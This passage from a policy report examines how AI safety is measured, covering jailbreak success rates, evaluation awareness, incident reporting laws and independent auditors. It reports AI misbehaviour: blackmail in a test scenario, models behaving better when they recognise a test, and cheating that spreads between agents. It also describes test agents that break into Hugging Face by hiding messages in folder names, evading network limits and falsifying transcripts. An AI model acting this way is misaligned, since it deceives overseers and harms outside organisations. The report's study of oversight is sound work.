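A real attacker would not stop after one attempt. If attempts were independent, 50 of them would give a 77% chance of at least one success against Astra and 96% against Neon, so a model that looks twice as safe on one attempt would have a much smaller advantage against a persistent attacker. Gray Swan found that chemical and biological safeguards weaken under sustained pressure. In practice, an attacker may learn from each failure, which makes later attempts more dangerous, or the developer may prevent later attempts by suspending the account after a few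 suspicious requests. A success rate per attempt doesn't measure either effect, so a standard should also include the success rate after a fixed, larger number of attempts and a description of the developer's account controls.

Testers can instead measure how long an expert needs to get around a model's safeguards. In December 2025, AISI reported that its experts had taken about 10 minutes to find a general way around one model's biological safeguards, and more than seven hours for a model released six months later. Hours of expert work are easier to interpret than a percentage because they give some indication of who could carry out the attack. They are harder to standardise, since the result depends on which experts the tester hires and what they already know. An attacker may also need only minutes once somebody has published a working method.

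A model's resistance to one kind of attack is a poor guide to its resistance to another. In an indirect prompt injection, an attacker hides instructions in material that an agent reads, such as a web page or, in the hospital's case, a referral letter. InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026), a Ukrainian version of a TechCrunch report, gives the chance that at least one of 15 different attacks of this kind succeeds against each model. Google's Gemini 4 Argon did best, at 2.3%, even though Google's models did worse on cheating than the best models from OpenAI and Anthropic. Nvidia's Nemotron 3.5 Super VL did worst, at 94.3%.

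A developer could get a perfect safeguard score by making its model refuse every request, including a hospital's questions about an overdose. Safeguard scores should therefore be reported alongside the share of legitimate requests that the model refuses.

### What an AILuminate grade means

MLCommons, a consortium of technology companies and universities, has published safety grades for AI models since December 2024 under the name AILuminate. It sends each model about 12,000 private prompts covering 12 kinds of hazard, including violent crime, self-harm, weapons and unqualified medical advice. It uses AI models to identify responses that violate its guidelines. The grade depends mostly on how the model compares with a reference level set from openly available models.

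| Grade | Share of responses that violate the guidelines |
|---|---|
| Excellent | Less than 0.1% |
| Very Good | Less than half the reference rate |
| Good | 0.5 to 1.5 times the reference rate |
| Fair | 1.5 to 3 times the reference rate |
| Poor | More than 3 times the reference rate |

AILuminate comes closer to a label than most AI tests, because every model gets the same kinds of prompts and is graded on the same scale. But "Good" means roughly typical for the reference models, which may not be good enough for a hospital. The grades are also coarse. If the reference rate were 2%, a model that violated the guidelines in 0.2% of responses and one that did so in 0.9% would both be "Very Good", although the second would fail more than four times as often.

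The prompts mostly resemble requests from ordinary users or unskilled wrongdoers, so the grade is weak evidence of how well a model's safeguards would hold against skilled attackers. In October 2025, MLCommons published an early version of a second benchmark that added known techniques for getting past safeguards. Text models' safety scores fell by about 20 percentage points on average.

### Why a safeguard score goes out of date

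A model's safeguards can become less effective even if nobody changes the model, because attackers improve. According to InternetUA, Zico Kolter, Gray Swan's co-founder and chief scientist, said that blunt attacks that once worked have been replaced by much more elaborate ones. Competitions deliberately speed up the search for new attacks so that developers can fix weaknesses before criminals find them. Kahn (2026), in *AI security company Gray Swan relaunches its red teaming contest*, reports that the contest offers $300,000 in prizes for new ways to break leading models.

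Results from different competitions are hard to compare. In a spring 2025 challenge that Gray Swan (2025) ran with AISI, participants made 1.8 million attacks on 22 models, and about 3.4% succeeded. In a November 2026 challenge, success rates ranged from 0.3% for the most resistant model to 11.4% for the least. The attackers, forbidden tasks and models all differed between the two challenges, so the figures can't show whether safeguards improved.

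A standard could include two dated scores for how well a model resists attacks. Testers would calculate the first from a fixed, private set of attacks, to show whether a new version of a model is more or less resistant than the last. They would calculate the second from the best attacks currently known and repeat that test for every model still on sale. Without the second score, a model that passed an easy test in January could look safer than one that faced much harder attacks in June.

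### When a model recognises a test

All these scores reflect how a model behaves in use only if it behaves the same way in tests. Like Volkswagen's software, AI models can sometimes recognise when they are being tested, which researchers call evaluation awareness. If a model behaves better when it suspects a test, its score will be too favourable.

Developers now openly discuss models' awareness that they are being tested. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) has a section on "metagaming", which is when a model reasons about how it is being tested or scored. The system card for its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, reports more signs that the model knew when it was in a test, as quoted in Mowshowitz's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (2026). Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) lists as a limitation that this evaluation awareness may be more common than the company believes. Its frequency is hard to measure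 because a model can recognise a test without mentioning it in its written reasoning.

Some experiments indicate how large the effect can be. In *Agentic Misalignment* (2025), Anthropic gave Claude Opus 4 control of a fictional company's email, told it that it would soon be replaced, and let it discover a manager's affair. The model resorted to blackmail in 55% of the runs where it said the situation was real, but in only 6.5% of those where it said it was in a test. The researchers had not assigned these beliefs at random, so other differences between the runs may explain part of the gap. Later that year, Anthropic came closer to testing causation by suppressing the internal activity that Claude Sonnet 4.5 showed when it recognised a test. Bad behaviour then became more common in some settings.

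A test could also make a model look worse than it would be if it knew the stakes, because a model that thinks it is in a simulation may see less reason to be careful. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four cases in which testers told Claude models that they were in a simulation without internet access. A configuration mistake had connected the models to the internet, and they broke into real companies' systems.

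Even experts with detailed records may not be able to tell whether a model behaves well in general or only when it recognises a test. In an AISI cybersecurity test with its cyber safeguards off, Claude Mythos 5 took unsanctioned actions affecting real people and organisations in 9 of 43 runs, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). Newer models behaved better, but XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that Anthropic and AISI disagreed about whether this was due to improved training or to the newer models realising that they were in a test. Buyers who saw only the improved score on a label would not know about this dispute.

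### Hidden tests and measurements from real use

Keeping test questions secret reduces contamination, but a model may still detect that an unfamiliar task looks artificial. Secret tests help more if testers build them from real work and change the style often, so that the tests share few features that a model could learn.

One way to test how a new model behaves is to have it redo tasks from real use. OpenAI's card for GPT-6 Astra includes a forecast of misbehaviour based on simulating the company's internal traffic from Codex, its coding agent. Tasks from ordinary work should be harder to recognise as a test, although a model might still notice that a website doesn't respond or that the dates are wrong. OpenAI's staff may also use the model differently from hospital staff.

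The most direct check is to review a random sample of real tasks after release. Suppose a model cheated in 0.8% of test runs and a regulator suspects that the rate in use is twice as high. If the tasks were independent, reviewing about 1,200 of them would give the regulator roughly an 80% chance of detecting the difference. A review of that size is affordable, especially if an AI monitor reads the tasks first and people check some of its work.

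Getting the sample is harder. A hospital's tasks contain patient records, so someone bound by its privacy rules would have to review them. Developers of models that anyone can download may have no logs. Reviewers will also miss some cheating, since real tasks rarely come with an answer key. If they catch half of the cheating in real use and nearly all of it in the test, the two measured rates would look about the same even if the model cheated twice as often in real use.

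User complaints cannot replace a random sample. Reward Hacking in the Wild's *Your AIs don't do what you want. This is really bad*, a collection of public posts, contains 3,607 unverified reports of misbehaving agents. Testers can use these reports to learn what kinds of behaviour to look for, but they cannot calculate how often agents misbehave without knowing the total number of tasks that agents carried out.

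Behaviour in use can also differ from test results because agents increasingly work in teams. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 experiments with about 20,000 agents built on six frontier models. Agents that rarely cheated alone did so 94% of the time after seeing a teammate's cheat accepted. Even after an AI reviewer had rejected a cheat, 34% of agents cheated. When Vaid connected 256 agents in a network, 44% of those with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2% of the others. A score from agents working alone could therefore be accurate and still mislead a hospital that uses one agent to draft letters and another to check them. A standard should include a separate team score if the developer sells the model for use in teams.

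### Separate scores for the model and the product

A behaviour score also depends on the instructions that come with a product. OpenAI found in two tests that the GPT-6.2 models were more likely than GPT-6 Astra to fail to mention obstacles that had blocked their work, such as a missing file. According to OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, instructions added to Codex substantially reduced these omissions. The underlying model had not changed, so a company that built its own tool on GPT-6.2 Astra would not get the benefit unless it wrote similar instructions.

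Instructions don't always work as intended. Kouremetis gave 22 models 23 cybersecurity tasks under three sets of instructions. With the strictest set, which listed prohibited behaviour and warned that cheating meant failure, the average rate of cheating fell from 33.0% to 8.5%. But it rose for four of the models, and the remaining cheating shifted from searching the web for answers to probing the test's infrastructure. A supplier that adds a warning to its product therefore needs to test it on the model the product uses.

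The developer should report a score for the model with minimal standard instructions. A company needs this score if it plans to build a tool or run a downloaded model itself. The seller of the finished product should report a second score with the product's instructions, filters and permissions in place. The hospital needs the second score for the letter-writing tool it would use. A supplier that rewrote the tool's instructions would have to repeat the test, even if the model stayed the same.

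## What does a record of incidents show?

A record of incidents, meaning events in which an AI system caused harm, shows harm that has already happened, whereas a test score is useful only if it predicts what a model will do in use. If one model's errors have put 40 patients on the wrong dose and another's have done so to four, the comparison doesn't depend on whether a test was realistic.

But the model with 40 incidents may have written a hundred times as many letters, and few developers publish how much their models are used. Companies and governments also disagree about what counts as an incident. A company that searches for incidents and publishes them will look worse than one that does neither. All of these problems arose with the best-documented AI incident so far.

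### The Hugging Face break-in

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The test, ExploitGym, requires an agent to exploit a software flaw and retrieve a piece of data, called a flag, as proof. The agents had reduced safeguards and no internet access, and each was meant to work alone. They could install software through Artifactory, a package store on OpenAI's network.

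OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that its models had never solved 198 of the test's 898 tasks and that some tasks turned out to be impossible. Agents that were stuck looked for ways to cheat. On July 8, one of them hid a request for help in the names of folders in Artifactory. Other agents found it and began using the folders to exchange messages. Agents also worked out how to make Artifactory contact the internet for them.

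On July 10, an agent collected 14 Hugging Face credentials that anyone could have found online. The next day, agents used previously unknown flaws to run commands on Hugging Face's servers. By July 12 they had taken keys to its databases, code and cloud accounts. They then returned to OpenAI's network and gained full control of a research cluster there on July 19.

| Date | Who knew or said what |
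|---|---|
| Late May | An OpenAI team sees agents using an earlier message board and reaching the internet |
| July 5 | OpenAI opens a security incident because agents have crashed Artifactory, but the leaders in charge don't know about the message board |
| July 16 | Hugging Face announces a break-in by an AI agent, without knowing whose |
| July 19–20 | A security alert leads OpenAI to the agents, and it connects them to Hugging Face |
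| July 21 | OpenAI publicly accepts that its models were responsible |
| August 26 | OpenAI and METR publish separate reports |

Hugging Face, the victim, reported the break-in first, in *Security incident disclosure* (2026). OpenAI disclosed it publicly a day after making the connection, but about eight weeks after its staff saw the first signs.

OpenAI let three people from AI safety groups, two from METR and one from Redwood Research, investigate at its offices for six days. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 had joined the attack. Some joined despite recognising that the attack was outside their task.

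OpenAI (2026) first said that the models had been trying to get the test's solutions, but METR concluded that they were mainly trying to learn how the scoring worked. The agents could already produce the flags by cheating, but they wrongly expected the scorer to read their transcripts and reject any flag they had not earned. Many therefore looked for ways to falsify the transcripts, and about 7% of the transcripts METR evaluated contained small falsified parts. An incident form completed in the first week would probably have recorded the wrong goal, and investigators can't fully trust logs that the agents were able to alter.

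OpenAI restricted the investigation to events between June 26 and July 13, excluded its own response, and could redact non-public information. METR therefore could not examine why OpenAI had not stopped the tests after the signs in May.

### Below the reporting threshold

California's SB 53 requires developers to report a "critical safety incident". The law's text, in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), lists four kinds:

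1. someone gains access to a frontier model's parameters, changes them or steals them, and this leads to death or injury
2. a catastrophic risk, as the law defines it, results in harm
3. a developer loses control of a model, causing death or injury
4. a model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk

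Jonathan Snow, a deputy director at California's Office of Emergency Services, told a hearing in August that the break-in "did not meet the threshold". Snow said the state had learned of this and similar incidents through voluntary disclosure, according to the transcript in CalMatters' *Assembly Standing Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection* (2026).

Nobody died or was injured, which leaves only the fourth category. Arnold and Llerena (2026), in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*, were unsure whether the break-in met any of that category's conditions, and especially doubted that it showed a materially higher catastrophic risk. They wrote in July, when outsiders didn't know whether the agents had tried to hide what they did. METR's evidence of falsified transcripts strengthens the case that the agents were deceptive, though they were trying to fool a scorer.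 Arnold and Llerena also point out that a developer may need to investigate to decide whether the law applies, but a report is meant to prompt that investigation.

New York and Illinois use the same definition, so their laws would have left the same doubt. The EU's definition is broader in some ways.

| | California | New York | EU |
|---|---|---|---|
| What developers report | The four kinds of critical safety incident | Same as California | Serious harm to health, property or the environment, lasting disruption of critical infrastructure, or violations of fundamental rights |
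| Normal deadline | 15 days after discovery | 72 hours | Under the Code of Practice, 2 to 15 days depending on the harm, with 5 for a serious cybersecurity breach |
| Imminent danger to life | 24 hours | 24 hours | No separate deadline |
| What follows | Anonymised annual totals from 2027 | Annual report from 2028 | No routine sharing of lessons with other developers |

California's reporting deadline runs from the discovery of the incident. New York's runs from the moment the developer determines that an incident has occurred, according to the governor's memo in Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025), so a company that investigates slowly gets more time. If New York's law had covered the break-in, OpenAI could have said that it made this determination on July 20, which would have made the report due on July 23.

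The reports contain very little. California asks for the date, the reasons the incident qualifies, a short description and whether the incident involved internal use. IRMI, an insurance education publisher, lists the same four items for New York. Neither state asks how much the developer had used the model, and a hospital can't use California's anonymised totals to compare developers.

OpenAI notified EU authorities, according to GovAI's *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, a policy brief from September. It is unclear whether EU law required this, because the EU wrote its definition of a serious incident for AI systems, meaning finished products, while the duty to report falls on developers of models. LawAI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* argues that regulators should read the definition in light of its purpose, because a literal reading could defeat that purpose.

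GovAI recommends that reporting rules cover near misses (events that could have caused harm but didn't) and incidents during training, testing and internal use. Independent investigators would examine serious cases. Developers would have to keep specified data and make it easier to trace an agent's actions to whoever ran it. They would also have to plan repairs, and someone would check that they made them and that other companies learned from the case. GovAI also recommends trying out legal protection for companies that report early and candidly.

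These changes would have brought the Hugging Face break-in to regulators' attention. They would help less with comparing the risk of models, because none of GovAI's seven headline proposals would require developers to report how much their models are used. OpenAI has also asked California to widen its law, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought*. OpenAI's proposal is narrower and would cover models that could get past another company's security and expose confidential information.

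### The cost of looking

In June 2026, an OpenAI agent breached a data portal belonging to Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. The Australian government didn't hear about it until September, according to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026). The prime minister called the direct effects minor but the incident "completely unacceptable". The incident would be near the bottom of a record ranked only by damage, although the delay is a good reason for concern.

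By mid-October OpenAI had published 19 cases of its agents misbehaving, most of them from May or June, as Fortune reported in *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* (2026). This count doesn't show that OpenAI's agents are the worst behaved, because the company may run more agents than others or have searched its records more thoroughly. Not every case came from the company. Mission Local reports that in September Reuters linked OpenAI to an undisclosed incident from May, in which agents took over a German website.

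Anthropic searched its own records after OpenAI's disclosure. A company representative told the California hearing that Anthropic had reviewed 141,000 test logs and found three cases in which its models had got into real organisations' systems. If Anthropic had not searched, it could have truthfully said that it knew of no such cases.

Its figures are unusual because they include a denominator, the number of chances for something to go wrong. Three cases in 141,000 logs is about 2 per 100,000, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 0.4 to 6. This rate comes from Anthropic's own tests, so it can't be used as an error rate for customers.

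Arnold and Llerena warn that companies that volunteer information will get more scrutiny than those that cooperate less. California's attorney general opened an investigation after OpenAI's disclosure, and the state sued in November, according to the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI* (2026). Even if such an investigation is entirely justified, other companies will notice what followed OpenAI's disclosure. METR acknowledges in its report that worry about discouraging companies from inviting investigators influenced some of its drafting and redaction decisions, though it stands by its conclusions.

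### What public databases can support

Public databases collect incidents that are already known. *Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development* (Kolt, Anderljung and colleagues, 2024) noted that the AI Incident Database held more than 2,000 reports but covered only tangible harms from AI systems already in use, not near misses. The OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, runs an incident monitor with broader categories and AI-written summaries.

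OECD's *Autonomous AI Agent Breaches Hugging Face Infrastructure* (2026) is dated July 20, the day before OpenAI accepted responsibility for the breach. The summary attributes it to "an autonomous AI agent" and doesn't name the developer. Anyone counting incidents by company from summaries like this would have missed the year's best-known case.

The count also depends on what counts as one incident. The Hugging Face case could be one break-in, 700 misbehaving agents, or at least five breaches, since OpenAI says the agents used exposed credentials to reach accounts on four other services. As of July 2025, AI incidents had no agreed definition, according to *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025).

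Like users' complaints about agents, database entries can show that a kind of failure happens but not how often. Journalists cover a famous company's rogue agents but may never report a wrong dose in one discharge letter. A rise in entries may also reflect more AI use or more press interest. METR has called for companies to log incidents systematically, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*. Such logs would at least reduce the dependence on news coverage.

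### From counts to rates

Suppose model A has had 20 incidents in 10 billion sessions and model B has had five in half a billion.

- Model A: 20 ÷ 10 = 2 incidents per billion sessions
- Model B: 5 ÷ 0.5 = 10 incidents per billion sessions

A has four times as many incidents as B but only a fifth of the rate. The incident counts are small, so chance can shift the rates a lot. The 95% intervals, about 1.2 to 3.1 per billion for A and 3.2 to 23 for B, nearly overlap.

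These rates are comparable only if both companies find the same share of their incidents. If A's developer finds one in ten and B's finds half, the true totals are 200 and 10. Both models then have a rate of 20 per billion, and the apparent difference comes entirely from the share of incidents each company found.

A clean record also needs a denominator. If each task independently has a chance *p* of causing an incident, the chance of seeing none in *n* tasks is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. To find the highest rate that is still reasonably compatible with a clean record, set this to 5%:

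*p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*) ≈ 3 ÷ *n*.

An AI model that completes 1,000 tasks without an incident could still have a true incident rate of up to about 0.3%. A small hospital might be satisfied with 1,000 letters and no serious error, but at a rate of 0.3%, a hospital chain that sends 10,000 letters a week would make 30 serious errors a week. Showing that the rate is below one in a million would take about three million tasks without an incident, and someone would have to check all of them.

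### Waymo's miles

Driverless cars have a much better denominator for incident rates, which is miles driven. Waymo analysed more than 270 million driverless miles up to June 2026 and found that its cars were in 82% fewer injury crashes than comparable human drivers, according to Fortune's *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans* (2026).

This comparison is possible partly because the cars record every mile automatically. Injury crashes are also hard to hide, because they are fairly clear events and usually involve someone outside the company. Since 2021, the US road safety regulator has required companies to report crashes involving automated driving. Police records and traffic data give researchers a crash rate for human drivers to compare with.

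The size of the advantage is still open to dispute. Waymo did the analysis itself. Police never hear about many minor crashes by human drivers, so researchers have to estimate how many are missing, and a higher estimate makes Waymo look better. City streets and freeways have different crash rates, so the comparison needs human drivers who use a similar mix of roads. It is also easier to crash less often than average drivers, some of whom are drunk or in old cars, than to crash less often than a sober driver in a new car.

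The injury rate also misses some dangerous behaviour. In November, California barred Waymo's cars from freeways after several entered a construction closure and one tried to get around police cars holding back traffic. Waymo says there were no collisions or injuries, so the incident did not add to the injury count.

Fatal crashes are too rare for even this many miles to show much about their rate. In *Driving to Safety* (2016), Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock of the RAND Corporation calculated that driverless cars would have to drive about 275 million miles without a death to show, with 95% confidence, that they were no deadlier than human drivers. That figure comes from applying the same formula, 3 ÷ *n*, to a human rate of about 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles.

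### What would count as a mile for AI?

| Unit | Advantage | Problem |
|---|---|---|
| Session | Developers can count it from their logs | A question about a recipe counts the same as a week of programming |
| Agent-hour | Long jobs count for more | A faster agent does more in an hour, so it can look more dangerous without making more errors per task |
| Task, grouped by permission | It separates agents that can only read from those that can act | Companies must agree on the groups and on where one task ends |

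Grouping tasks by permission looks like the best choice, because an agent that can only read a patient's record can't send the wrong letter. A simple set of levels could be reading, drafting, acting after a person approves, and acting alone.

Without this grouping, a model's incident rate may mostly reflect what customers use it for. Suppose two models each do a billion tasks. Both cause 1 incident per 100 million tasks when they can only read and 50 when they can act.

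| | Read-only tasks | Tasks with power to act | Total incidents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 900 million | 100 million | 9 + 50 = 59 |
| Model B | 500 million | 500 million | 5 + 250 = 255 |

Model B appears more than four times as dangerous, although the two models are equally safe at each level. A hospital that wants an agent to send letters should compare the two models' rates on tasks where they have the power to act.

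Developers would have to count internal testing separately. The Hugging Face agents were in a test with reduced safeguards, so dividing that break-in by the number of customer sessions would give a meaningless rate. For downloadable models, hospitals and other large users could supply counts the developer lacks, but only for the tasks they see.

### The lesson from aviation

In December 1974, a TWA airliner approaching Washington hit a mountain in Virginia, killing all 92 people on board. The crew had descended too early after misunderstanding a clearance from air traffic control. Six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had made the same mistake and narrowly missed the same mountain. United had warned its own pilots, but the warning had not reached TWA's pilots.

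The United States then set up the Aviation Safety Reporting System, which NASA has run since 1976. Pilots, controllers and others report near misses to NASA, which removes identifying details before sharing the lessons. The aviation regulator generally won't penalise someone for an unintentional violation if they report it within ten days, but this protection doesn't cover accidents or crimes. NASA receives roughly 100,000 reports a year, probably far more than it would if people were punished for what they reported.

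The reports are much less useful for comparing airlines. NASA warns that people choose whether to report, so the number of reports doesn't measure how common a problem is. An airline with many reports might have dangerous pilots or pilots who readily admit mistakes. If regulators ranked airlines by these reports, pilots would have a reason to stop sending them.

Confidential reports of near misses could help AI developers fix weaknesses before anyone gets hurt, and Kolt and colleagues suggest sharing safety information only with developers that contribute their own. But a hospital could not use such reports to choose a model. Aviation has the same trade-off and handles accidents separately from near misses, with mandatory reporting and public investigations. A similar division for AI would make harmful incidents public and keep most near-miss reports confidential.

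AI reports would be harder to keep anonymous than pilots' reports. The United States has hundreds of thousands of pilots but only a handful of frontier developers, and an account of 1,200 agents sharing a message board would have pointed to very few companies. Protecting those who report could also let a company hide a pattern of carelessness by presenting it as a series of near misses, so a regulator would need to know who was reporting even if the public didn't.

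### Rare disasters and new models

Even a complete record of past incidents gives little evidence about the risk of a catastrophe. If the chance of an AI catastrophe is 1 in 1,000 each year, there is a 99% chance that a decade will pass without one. If the risk is ten times higher, that chance is still 90%. A decade without a catastrophe would therefore barely help a regulator tell which risk is the true one. Near misses can help more because they show how a catastrophe might begin and which safeguards failed, but turning them into a probability takes the kind of theory that counting incidents was supposed to make unnecessary.

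A model released last week has almost no record of incidents. Its predecessor's record is a weak substitute, because behaviour can change a lot between versions. The main model behind the Hugging Face break-in was an internal research model that OpenAI never planned to release, so it had no public record.

A popular model could be used enough within days to provide the denominator for a rate of common harms, but finding and publishing its incidents takes longer. The Australian government learned of the Medicare breach about three months after it happened. Developers replace models so quickly that a buyer relying on incidents might not learn of a model's worst failures until a newer version was on sale.

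## Who should check the facts, and which should be public?

Developers measure most of these facts themselves, and companies that report their own numbers may misstate them, as some nursing homes and carmakers have. Outside checkers could help, but they may also be biased, especially if a company can choose, pay and replace its own checker.

### Pollution auditors in Gujarat

Since 1996, the Indian state of Gujarat has made its more polluting factories submit a yearly audit. Each factory hires an audit firm, which visits three times a year, measures the pollution and reports to the state regulator. The rules included safeguards, such as a ban on auditing the same factory for more than three years in a row. Even so, auditors often charged less than the measurements would have cost, which suggests that some never took them.

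Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, tested a different system together with the regulator. Their experiment lasted two years and included all 473 eligible plants in two industrial regions. Half the plants, chosen at random, kept hiring their own auditors. For the others, the researchers made four changes:

1. Each plant had to use an auditor whom the researchers had assigned at random.
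2. A central pool paid the auditors a flat fee that covered the cost of measuring and left a modest profit.
3. An independent agency repeated a random 20% of the readings without warning, usually within a couple of weeks.
4. From the second year, auditors' pay depended on how closely their readings matched the agency's.

Under the old system, 29% of audits falsely reported that a reading was within the legal limit, and many of the false figures were just below it. The new system cut false reports by 23 percentage points, or 80%. Some audit firms worked under both systems at once and reported more truthfully under the new one, so the improvement came from the incentives and not from a more honest set of auditors.

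The factories responded by cutting their pollution by an average of 0.21 standard deviations, roughly enough to move a factory from the 50th percentile to the 42nd. The dirtiest factories made the largest cuts, probably because the regulator kept its harshest penalties for them.

Duflo and colleagues introduced the four changes together, so they can't say how much each one contributed. But the repeat visits may have been a strong deterrent. An audit team could cover up to 15 plants a year. If each plant had a 20% chance of a repeat visit, a team that invented its readings at all 15 had only a 3.5% chance (0.8¹⁵) of avoiding them all. At the same rate, an AI evaluator that invented its results for three clients would have a 51% chance of avoiding a repeat test. To make discovery as likely as in Gujarat, a regulator would have to give each of those clients about a 67% chance of a repeat test.

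### Who pays for a bond rating

Credit rating agencies have the same conflict of interest, since most are paid by the companies whose bonds they rate. Investors used to pay for the ratings, but Moody's began charging the companies in 1970 and Standard & Poor's followed in 1974. In a 2012 study, John Jiang, Mary Harris Stanford and Yuan Xie compared the two agencies' ratings of the same bonds. Moody's ratings were higher on average while only Moody's charged the companies. After Standard & Poor's switched, its ratings rose to about the same level.

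Duflo and colleagues cite a more recent comparison of two rating agencies, one paid by companies and the other by investors. Their ratings of the same company differed more when the company-paid agency had more business at stake. This is weaker evidence than the experiment in Gujarat because nobody assigned payment methods at random, but it supports the same conclusion.

### Who checks AI developers now

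Outsiders used to test most AI models shortly before release, if at all. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that this is too late, because a model may do harm inside the company long before release. Risk also depends on how the company monitors its models and responds to warning signs, which outsiders can't learn from the finished model. Apollo evaluates models for a living, so it would gain from wider access, but the Hugging Face break-in supports its argument, since the main model involved was never meant for release.

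Companies have recently begun to let evaluators work inside their offices. In October 2026 Anthropic gave six METR employees "employee-like access" (Anthropic, *An update on independent evaluators*, 2026). In November OpenAI signed agreements with Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce (OpenAI, *Our first phase of embedded assessments*). The European Commission can also demand access under the AI Act, and since August 2026 it has been able to enforce its demands with fines.

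| | METR at Anthropic | OpenAI's four assessors | European Commission |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who chooses the evaluator | Anthropic, with METR's agreement | OpenAI, with each assessor's agreement | The Commission, which can appoint outside experts |
| Access | Company equipment, workspace and internal tools | A scope agreed for each assessor | Documents and the model, including source code |
| What the company can hold back from the public | Some sensitive information, through redactions | Confidential information, and it can ask for a delay | The Commission must protect trade secrets |
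| Who publishes the findings | METR, without a veto from Anthropic | Each assessor | The Commission has no duty to publish an evaluation |

OpenAI's arrangement is narrower than Anthropic's. Apollo has six people at OpenAI for four months to study whether models try to undermine human control, according to Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026). Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week review of OpenAI's own tests for deception, manipulation and cheating. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised "employee level" access, but the pilot is much more restrictive, according to NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, agrees but calls the partners credible and their investigations valuable.

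OpenAI agreed that Apollo can publicly explain the conditions and limits of its work, and other evaluators should have the same term. If an evaluator finds no problem, readers need to know which systems it could examine.

METR took no payment from Anthropic for its latest assessment, although it accepted free use of Anthropic's models, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). The European Commission pays for its own work. Anthropic has much closer financial ties to another of its evaluators, the consulting firm Accenture. *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Anthropic pays Accenture directly and that each company expects to invest at least $1 billion over five years. Accenture is also the largest user of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool. Anthropic said that pooled or government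 money would be better, but that neither was available yet.

Refusing payment doesn't make an evaluator fully independent, because the company can still decide not to invite it back. METR has been willing to criticise a company that gives it access. Its review of Anthropic's February risk report found that the report did not adequately support its conclusion about the risks of automating AI research (METR, 2026). But an AI developer can choose a gentler auditor, which a factory in Gujarat could not do. Only the Commission has comparable power over developers. It can fine one that refuses access up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

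A hospital couldn't learn how often a model makes up drug doses from any of the company arrangements, because the evaluators concentrate on catastrophic risks and on what happens inside the company. An outside laboratory could test for ordinary errors like these by buying access as any other customer would. It would need no invitation, and a developer would find it harder to prepare a special version of the model for a customer it couldn't identify.

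### A conclusion without most of its evidence

In November, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) showed both the value and the limits of deep access. METR staff spent eleven weeks at Anthropic, held about fifteen interviews and examined internal data on test scores, computing, staff numbers and AI use. They estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025.

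The estimate is very uncertain. According to Bot Mutiny, METR would not have been surprised by a figure of 1.3 or 3. Scores on Anthropic's capability index were rising 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8, but an analysis that included other developers' models gave 1.4. METR also guessed that AI was responsible for about 80% of the acceleration.

Outsiders can do little to check these judgements. Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence that METR had found most informative, because it could help other developers move faster. METR could share its main conclusions freely and published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. Readers know roughly what is missing but have to trust METR's interpretation of it, even though METR says that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations.

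The private evidence helped METR check what Anthropic had told the public. In August, Anthropic's public risk report said AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". According to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), the private version was less definite. Its central estimate was just below 2, and it said the true figure could plausibly be higher. METR calculated that one of the company's main indicators implied a factor of 1.97.

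The difference between 1.97 and 2 is trivial as a measurement, but 2 was the figure Anthropic had chosen to mention. METR agreed in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) that the catastrophic risk from the models in use in July was low. It also thought it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold, which readers of the public report could not have worked out.

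Redactions do not always matter this much. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI took part in an earlier METR study of whether AI agents inside the companies could escape control. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* states that the companies redacted nothing important to its conclusions, apart from a few exceptions marked in the text.

*Evidence about risk should be transparent* (Cotra, 2026) makes a more basic objection to relying on auditors. Auditors need a standard to audit against, and nobody has a settled method for measuring whether an AI system might try to take control from people. If only a few evaluators can see the evidence, other researchers can't argue about what it means, and a good standard may never develop.

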